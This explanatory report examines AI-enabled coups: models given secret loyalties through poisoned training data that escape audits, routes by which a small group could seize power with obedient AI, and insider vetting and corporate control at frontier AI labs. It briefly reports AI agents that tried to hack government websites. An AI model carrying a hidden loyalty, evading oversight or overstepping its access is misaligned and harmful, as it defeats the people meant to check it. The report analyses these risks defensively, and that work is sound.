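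The people who would most need auditing may also control what the auditors see. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model would probably have missed these secret loyalties, and a chief executive who had planted one would have a strong reason to withhold the training data. Even with the data, an auditor can't be certain that a model has no secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in their summary of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that innocent-looking training data can also change a model's behaviour. The paper calls for technical defences because a secret loyalty is designed to escape ordinary oversight.

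Dave Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if it took hold as intended, stayed hidden, and the AI had enough skill and access to do great harm. He thinks attackers can already make a loyalty take hold as intended, or soon will be able to, and he is least sure about whether it would stay hidden. He expects AI systems to have enough skill and access once they can do AI research themselves. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) puts the start of the danger at about the same stage.

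Banerjee also thinks secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful aims that AI systems develop by accident. Somebody has to plant a loyalty, and that person benefits from it or works for someone who does. He counts about 25 people or offices worth checking first, such as company chiefs and senior officials of hostile states, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with the necessary access. If investigators catch the culprit, they can keep that person away from the next model.

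He suggests watching what people ask their AI researchers to do, because an attacker would probably have to put his plan into words. This could catch a rogue engineer, but not an executive who can delete the logs, unless someone outside his control keeps a copy. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and AI systems among those who might tamper with a model. It describes an insider as limited to one person's access and skill, but that limit would not apply to a chief executive with thousands of AI engineers.

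### Routes to power

A small group could use military AI to seize power. A head of state could order robots that put his commands above the law to seize the capital. A developer could do the same with robots that were secretly loyal to him, or a group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over robots that had been loyal to the state. Only part of the army would have to be robots, since, as Forethought points out, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

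A company could also build its own military force. Today nobody can raise a private army in a democracy without many people noticing, because it takes recruits, weapons and years of preparation. But suppose a company's AI systems have replaced its staff, designed new machines and filled its factories with general-purpose robots. If the government then tried to break up the company, its chief executive could order those robots to make weapons. Unlike the other military routes, this one does not require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons.

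An elected leader may not need robots. Political scientists use the term "backsliding" for the gradual removal of checks on a leader from within the political system. AI could help by doing work the government now lacks the staff for, such as searching every opponent's tax returns for mistakes. If AI systems also replaced the officials who run elections, there might be no one in the office to object to an improper order. The leader's AI advisers could also look for legal loopholes and write campaign messages.

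Citizens might also lose some of their bargaining power. Governments funded by oil money are often less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes. Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

The elected leader's route probably needs the least new technology. Courts and newspapers could object at each stage, but each step might be legal, or close enough that lawyers disagree. People may therefore find it harder to recognize than a military coup.

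### What has to be true

The argument depends on AI systems being able to replace staff, rivals being unable to close the lead quickly, and the systems reliably obeying whoever is in control. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent. The combined chance would probably be higher in practice, because an AI that could do research might both replace staff and extend its owner's lead. Nobody knows the real chances, so the evidence on each condition matters more than the combined figure.

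**Replacing staff.** AI companies have gone furthest in replacing their own engineers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90 per cent of the code the company adds to its software. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. People still set the general direction and decide what to release.

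People already review very little AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all records. The company says that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for a human. Without those waits, the same work could finish up to five times as fast, so managers have a strong reason to take people out of the process even if nobody is planning a coup.

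These figures come from the companies. They cover software work, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could replace soldiers, police officers or electricians. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour after mass production, but it accepts that robots need much more development before they match people at every task.

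**A lasting lead.** Several companies were building frontier models in 2026, and none was known to have the kind of lead the argument requires. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies expect that an early advantage could become a lasting one once models help build their successors. Companies have a commercial reason to say this, but it could still be true. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

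Sceptics reply that rivals catch up, thieves steal models and some companies publish their weights, so any monopoly would soon end. How much protection this gives depends on how fast AI improves. Pistillo and colleagues say that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival six months behind has a system about a third as capable, since 2^(6/4) is 2.8. If AI research sped up until capabilities doubled every month, the same rival's system would be 1/64 as capable, since 2^6 is 64. A copied model is also much less useful to someone with a thousandth of the computers.

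A company that doesn't lead in AI overall can still be the only one with a particular capability for a while. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It gave selected organisations, including Apple and Google, early access so they could repair their software. This was a sensible way to protect them from hackers, but it meant that one company decided who received the protection.

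Developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will do as they are told. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies. This should worry a would-be dictator, because a system that overthrew the government for him might then turn on him. But that risk does little to protect everyone else. Forethought points out that a ruler could mistake a disobedient system for a loyal one, and his coup might succeed before he found out.

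Physical limits are the best reason to expect a delay. A usurper would need chips, electricity, metal and factories, and the factories that make the most advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Workers could cut the power to a data centre if they found out in time and no robots guarded it. Banerjee thinks it may take a long time before AI can control robots on the necessary scale. These limits do much less to stop an elected leader who already commands an army and a police force.

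### Why such rule might last

Most dictators have had more to fear from their colleagues than from popular uprisings. Insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, according to the political scientist Milan Svolik. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce could replace his generals and ministers with AI systems that, if they worked as intended, would have no ambitions of their own.

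A ruler with a dominant AI could also ignore strikes. The strike against Kapp worked because Berlin could not run without its workers, whereas a state whose machines ran the trains and power stations could carry on. Foreign enemies have ended other dictatorships, but if the coup took place in the country with the most advanced AI, its rulers might become too strong for any other country to challenge. Forethought adds that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals, perhaps long after his death.

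This is the most speculative part of the argument, because nobody has used AI systems to run a state, even briefly. The systems could break down, develop other aims or interpret a dead ruler's wishes in ways he would have hated. Two leaders who had seized power together might also turn on each other while they still needed human help.

People asked to help a small group seize power with AI would have good reason to hesitate. A general who supports a coup today expects to be useful to the new ruler afterwards. If AI could replace him, he would be helping to make himself unnecessary, and he couldn't rely on the ruler's gratitude. People who understood this early enough might refuse while the group still needed their help.

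### One developer or several?

Some people have serious reasons for wanting a single project, perhaps run by a government, to build the most advanced AI. Companies racing each other have less time for safety tests, and if one is cautious, another may overtake it. A single project could take longer and spend more on safety. It would also have fewer copies of the weights to guard, so terrorists and hostile states would have fewer chances to steal them.

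Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single developer. The single developer's risk may be even lower, since it can put all its security staff in one place.

For a coup, the calculation instead favours having several developers. Suppose a usurper has a 10 per cent chance of gaining secret control of each developer's AI, and needs at least three of the five to overpower the others. If the chances are independent, he has a 0.86 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 10 per cent if there is only one developer. Concentration is therefore safer when one failure anywhere is enough to cause the disaster, as with a stolen model that can design a biological weapon, while dispersal is safer when the disaster requires control of most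 of the systems.

As with key holders, spreading AI across five developers helps much less if one government can pressure them all. It hardly helps if one company is far ahead of the others, because a usurper would need only that one.

Forethought argues against a single project unless one is needed to reduce other dangers, partly because it would be hard to check. If only one project understood the most advanced systems, outsiders could not tell whether it had built a secret loyalty into them, and no comparable AI could review its work. Without competitors for customers, it would also have less reason to share its best systems. Supporters of a single project could reply that governments can divide control of it. That is possible, but the divisions would have to withstand the officials running the project, who would have an exceptionally strong incentive to remove them.

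### Is a human takeover worse than an AI takeover?

Many researchers worry more about AI systems seizing power for themselves than about people using AI to seize it. The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) presents coups by people as a danger that could be comparably important. Davidson has also argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse.

One argument for his view is that someone ruthless enough to seize a country may be more vindictive than the average person, while companies at least try to train their AI systems to be considerate. But an AI with strange aims might have no use for people, whereas a human dictator would probably want people to rule. He might also have friends or children, or have a change of heart. Which outcome is worse therefore depends on the dictator and the AI one imagines, and there is no data on either.

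People have carried out hundreds of coups with much weaker tools, so it is plausible that a small group would try to seize power with a dominant AI. No AI has taken over on its own, but that may only be because earlier systems were too weak. This history isn't enough to estimate the probability of either kind of takeover.

The comparison still matters when a measure reduces one danger and increases the other. Let *h* be the harm of a human takeover as a share of the harm of an AI takeover. Suppose that a measure lowers the chance of a human takeover by *x* percentage points and raises the chance of an AI takeover by *y*. It reduces the expected harm only if:

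*h* × *x* > *y*

If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI itself, a measure that cuts the risk of human takeover by 5 percentage points is worth adopting only if it raises the risk of AI takeover by less than half a point. Breaking up a cautious central project might fail this test if it set off a race. Audits of training data easily pass it, because they can reveal both a planted loyalty and some of the faults that make an AI dangerous by itself.

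Someone who accepts the figure of a tenth would have reason to welcome a human coup as a way to end the race to build AI only if the coup itself were unlikely to lead to an AI takeover. But a usurper whom most people oppose would have to trust his AI systems with weapons, and could not easily find people to supervise them. A coup might also leave a rival country racing as hard as before.

### What could prevent it

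Forethought recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of access and authority.

| Route to power | Proposed safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that obey one leader | Divide command so that nobody controls enough of them for a coup | Commanders want fast decisions in a war |
| Secret loyalty in military systems | Buy from several developers and audit each one's code and training data | The developers may all rely on the same AI |
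| Hacking of military systems | Use the strongest AI to repair critical systems before releasing it widely | The skill that finds a flaw to repair also finds one to attack |
| A secretly built private force | Government oversight of AI weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons | An ordinary robot factory looks harmless |
| An elected leader who removes checks | Forbid partisan use of government AI and give the legislature equally good systems | The leader's own party may have to enforce the rule |

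A company could also train its AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials have provided. The rule is hard to write because, in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and the AI would have to decide whom to believe. If it always deferred to an appointed committee, the committee could seize power instead. Forethought has no complete answer, but recommends testing the rules beforehand against very many unusual cases.

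Security also has to guard against the company's own leaders. Forethought wants several people to review any code used to build a model, and outside auditors to inspect the model, its training data and the code. It also suggests that companies record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies of it in several places, so that anyone could later check whether the weights had changed. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty planted during training.

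Forethought admits that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards, but thinks many would never try. It expects some usurpers to be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling protections to get it. A government also can't rewrite a contract with an AI company by itself, and legislators with their own access to the AI would resist losing it. The people who could resist have more leverage before AI can do their jobs, so Forethought wants the safeguards in place before the systems are good enough to help with a coup.

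## How do AI companies vet people with access to their strongest models?

An AI company can decide today whom to hire and what each person can access, while laws and outside audits take years to arrange. Frontier AI companies check new staff, limit access to the model weights and teach employees to recognise spies. They have disclosed much less about how thorough the checks are or how many people can access the weights.

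An insider can also do great harm without copying the weights, by misusing an unreleased model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some employees may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters. One of them could ask such a model for help with a cyberattack, or tamper with the training of its successor.

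### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to protect their strongest models against insider threats. The code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aim, and it largely decides for itself how thorough its background checks are.

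OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the company's security team has experience in insider risk and physical security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In November 2026, the company was advertising for an investigator with counterintelligence skills, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

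Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to the weights of its strongest models. This was one of more than 100 controls, but Anthropic also said that the security standard behind them did not cover sophisticated insiders, the people for whom vetting matters most. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained the standard. It has also put a former deputy director of the CIA and a former NSA cybersecurity chief on an advisory council, though outsiders can't tell from these appointments how it vets an ordinary engineer.

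Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities, using a scale devised at RAND, an American research institute.

All three companies warn their staff about spies. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The Journal reported that OpenAI also warns staff about offers of money or romance, and tells them to wipe their whiteboards in case a cleaner is a spy and not to wear its logo outside the office. Such training is cheap and may help a loyal employee notice a manipulator, but it doesn't stop someone who has already decided to betray the company.

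California and New York require frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for it. Delaney and colleagues want each company to report how it vets people, how often staff break security rules and how many have each level of access. They acknowledge that their advice on insiders goes beyond current industry practice. These reports would go to regulators in confidence, because a public account could guide a malicious insider. That is a good reason to hide what triggers an alarm, but a weaker one to hide how many people can copy the weights, since the number would hardly help a thief and would let outsiders compare companies.

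### Complaints about access at OpenAI

The five people who spoke to Reuters about wide access to OpenAI's code, in a report carried by NDTV, also described years of internal complaints. Staff had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about those concerns. OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Three of the five said that employees often modified the tools used to stress-test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security flaws.

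OpenAI pointed to the stricter controls on its most sensitive work and said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. An executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, which suggests that managers saw something to fix. Both accounts may be largely right, because the complaints go back years and much of the reply concerns the present.

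Some outside evidence suggests that access was still broad that summer. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems that included the main code store. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. The code store's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. When thousands of people can open the same files, any one of them could misuse that access or have their password stolen.

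### Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. The material included designs for custom hardware and software for training advanced AI.

Much of the public detail about Ding's theft comes from the original indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade* alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese companies. According to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), prosecutors said that one of them offered to make him chief technology officer within weeks of the first theft. He founded the other, and told Google about neither. He pasted text from Google's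 files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google learned of his outside work only after he resigned in December 2023, when it heard that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Surveillance footage then showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

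A deeper background check at hiring would probably not have stopped him, because prosecutors say the job offer came after the thefts began. A yearly declaration of outside work, checked against company registers, might have caught him. A routine comparison of door records with his login locations might have too.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It was in a San Francisco conference room where executives met and briefed government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him.

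He is charged with using, or trying to use, an electronic or other device "to intercept oral communications", according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, a point his lawyer stressed in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026).

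The complaint alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room many times, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. He allegedly asked an internal tool where the executives met and used it to find out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse asked how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors also say he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

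Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Later that month, Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors had told the court the week before that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. At the hearing, prosecutors said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which were of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. No court has tested those claims, and an engineer may have secret material on his computer for legitimate reasons.

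On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The court set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay.

If the complaint is accurate, the engineer left traces in OpenAI's systems before anyone looked behind the television, much as Robert Hanssen did in the FBI's. Looking up a meeting room is normal, but if an engineer asks where the executives meet in a building where he has no meetings, and which of them will see a particular foreign government, it might be worth having someone in security quietly ask him about it.

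### What RAND asks of personnel

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company could probably resist. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, estimate in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that an AI company could reach the third level, which is meant to stop moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year. The fourth would take two or three years. The fifth, which is meant to stop the best-funded states, would take at least five years and require government help, including counterintelligence officers who could detect infiltrators.

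RAND's report recommends cutting the number of people authorised to access a model's weights and running a programme to detect insider threats among those who remain.

A simple calculation supports that order. Suppose that each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one of *n* people is dangerous is:

P(at least one dangerous) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

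With 500 people, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 39 per cent. If vetting removed half of the dangerous people before they got access, it would fall to about 22 per cent. If the company did no extra vetting but cut the list to 50 people, it would fall to about 5 per cent. Few vetting schemes could reduce the chance that much, and the company can cut the list without accusing anyone. However, engineers who lose access would work more slowly, and if the list were too short, there could be nobody able to repair the system in an emergency.

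### Clearances for AI researchers

Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Better vetting ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, so the exact rank means little, but the experts evidently didn't expect vetting to solve the problem.

An ordinary commercial background check typically covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues argue that it can't reveal a debt that makes someone easier to bribe or a relationship with a foreign intelligence service. A US clearance investigation covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph. The legal penalty for lying is also heavier, since someone who lies on a government form may go to prison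 rather than just lose the job.

They describe two ways to adapt the system. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts, or it could investigate only selected matters, such as links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Either way, a company would set several levels of access, with deeper checks for higher levels. It would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly. It would also need trained security officers, whom many companies would have to hire from outside firms.

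Two of their examples support different remedies. North Korean workers have obtained American technology jobs under stolen identities, sometimes with AI-generated photographs, and stronger identity checks at hiring could stop many of them. Ding's case, which they also cite, better supports checks that continue after hiring, like the continuous vetting of clearance holders.

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow research, drive away talented people and leave a company dependent on the few people it has cleared. Clearances would also give the government influence over who can work on the strongest models. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and ordered the suspension of clearances held by Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne. An administration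 that could do the same to an AI company's engineers could put pressure on its managers. A clearance scheme would therefore need an appeals process that neither the company nor the president controls, which the Energy Department does not give its nuclear workers.

### The government's offer of help

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI in national security, to officials including the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the CIA and the FBI. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships were to cover sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together, and help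 with securing data centres and vetting staff. The deadline fell on 3 October, three days after OpenAI found the recorder.

The offer is voluntary, so a company that thinks vetting would slow its hiring can decline. Companies that accept could have an applicant's contacts compared with secret files on foreign agents, which only the government can do. But an agency may be unwilling to explain why it considers a candidate a risk. The company could then reject an innocent person, who would have no chance to correct a mistake such as being confused with someone of the same name.

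### The dispute over foreign-born staff

Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi. Some Trump administration officials consider it a security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with the Chinese government. The worry has a reasonable basis, because a government can threaten an engineer's parents if they live under its control, even if she is loyal to her employer.

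The companies also depend on foreign nationals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta employ large numbers of them, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. An American company that turned them away would weaken its research and might send them to its competitors in China.

Nationality is also a crude way to find spies. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,500 of them foreign nationals, and 4 of its 5 spies are in that group. A foreign employee is then more than nine times as likely to be a spy as an American one. Yet if the company dismissed all 1,500, it would lose 1,496 harmless people and still employ one spy. The remaining staff might also watch less carefully because they thought the danger had gone.

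Spies aren't always citizens of the country they spy for. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who had worked at Twitter, of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on data about the kingdom's critics. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars, so checking his finances might have been more useful than checking his nationality. The North Korean workers could also pass a nationality check, because the stolen identities they use can belong to Americans.

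*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes that AI companies vet people according to risk, to protect national security while still recruiting the best researchers from abroad. An engineer with access to a model's weights could be asked about undeclared contacts with officials, money from foreign companies and relatives whom a government could threaten. An engineer with such relatives might keep her job but work on systems that don't hold the weights. American candidates for the same post would answer the same questions.

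Individual vetting takes more time and money than a rule based on nationality, and investigators may struggle to verify someone's history in a country that won't cooperate. They could also base their decisions on nationality while claiming to judge each person individually. A company could check for this by comparing refusal rates for people with similar finances and contacts but different nationalities.

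### Psychological assessment

No frontier AI company appears to have announced using psychological tests on staff with access to its strongest models, and the Wall Street Journal and Reuters articles on the companies' training and hiring don't mention any. This is weak evidence that they don't use such tests, because a company could test people without announcing it. Gekker and colleagues don't propose personality tests. They note that clearance investigators look at mental health treatment, but they leave it out of their list of risks for AI companies to examine, which includes debt, foreign contacts and drug use.

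The omission is probably wise for most engineers, because such tests predict betrayal weakly and people readily hide an illness that could lose them their jobs. The case for looking closely at character is stronger for the few who direct everyone else, but they are also the hardest people for their own staff to examine. "Security teams don't have a veto," Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security chiefs, told Reuters in the report carried by The Straits Times.

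## Who can direct or remove the leaders of AI companies?

A security team without a veto relies on the chief executive to listen. Whether anyone can overrule the chief executive depends mainly on who elects the directors. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. In each of the five companies below, however, one person or a small group has special control over the vote.

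| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could force out the chief executive | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors | The company's board, or the Foundation by replacing that board | New structure in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four of seven; the founders can decide the other three | A majority of the board | Listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 |
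| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes | Alphabet's board, or Page and Brin if they agree | None of note |
| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | In practice, only Zuckerberg | None of note |
| xAI | Shareholders of its parent, SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes | In practice, only Musk | SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed in June |

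### Founders nobody can outvote

Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but controls about 60 per cent of the votes, because nearly all his shares carry ten votes each while most others carry one. Meta's board could dismiss him, but he could then replace the directors who voted to do so.

Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so neither controls the company alone. Neither has managed it day to day since 2019. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. DeepMind spent years asking for a legal structure that would put its most powerful AI partly beyond Google's control, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

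Musk has kept control of his AI company through a merger and an acquisition. It merged with X, his social network, in 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it went public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing gave the public more information about the company but no practical way to dismiss Musk.

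A founder with this much control can delay a profitable model because it seems dangerous, and impatient investors can't stop him. He can also release a model against everybody's advice. Shareholders have to trust his judgement in both cases, and they can't correct him if his judgement gets worse.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem. In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no right to choose directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, held no direct stake in the company. That June, he said it was important that the board could fire him.

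On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

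Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI board's legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but the directors soon found that they could not run the company without him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so some had a financial motive as well as loyalty to him.

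By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new directors.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also noted that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

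Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later gave her reasons. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the board had good grounds but explained them too late. An earlier explanation might have won over some employees, though probably not those who were waiting to sell their shares.

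Soldiers and officials have stopped coups by refusing to cooperate, but at OpenAI the same kind of refusal protected a leader from the board that was supposed to supervise him. Refusal helps whichever side the staff trust, and the staff may be wrong. If AI systems take over their work, a future board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, or the chief executive might find it easier to ignore the board and keep running the company.

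OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company and can remove them, although it owned only about a quarter of the company at the time. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. But almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards when the structure took effect, so the Foundation would have found it hard to act as an outside check on the company's directors.

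### What the founders of OpenAI feared

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company and its leaders in 2024, claiming they had betrayed its charitable purpose. The lawsuit revealed years of private messages about who should control advanced AI.

In 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it, at least at first. That September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, an AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. The founders had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis might create. Sutskever argued that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He also had doubts about Altman,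 and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk replied that he had had enough, and talks on a for-profit company under his control collapsed. OpenAI, his opponent in court, later claimed that he had also talked about his children controlling AGI after him. Sutskever's email is harder to dismiss as a legal tactic because he wrote it long before the lawsuit. The founders objected to anyone having that much power, even someone who promised to give it up, so their objection didn't depend on thinking Musk wicked.

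Sutskever also testified in the lawsuit about the 2023 dismissal. He said he had written the independent directors a memo of about 50 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, much of it based on material from another executive, Mira Murati. He had considered acting for at least a year, but waited until the board no longer had a majority friendly to Altman. A board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use while most of its members are friendly to him.

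Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict left Altman in charge without settling whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. Musk said he would appeal.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Most of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, but they divided control of their own company differently. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the shares it sold carried one vote each. Most of the power lies with two special shares, which pay their holders nothing.

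According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. A separate company, owned by Anthropic's seven founders, holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Any four of the founders can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

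The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have 50.1 + 7 × 1.6, or about 61 per cent, almost the same as Zuckerberg. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three other founders to agree before he can use the special share. The other founders include his sister Daniela, who is president of the company and chairs its board.

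NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its chosen directors to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would. The trustees also have no authority over daily management, so they can't order Anthropic to hold back a model.

The trust has sometimes left part of its power unused. One of the directors it had appointed resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The three remaining trust appointees could therefore tie with the other three directors but not outvote them. Under the rules at the time, Amodei would break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own dismissal.

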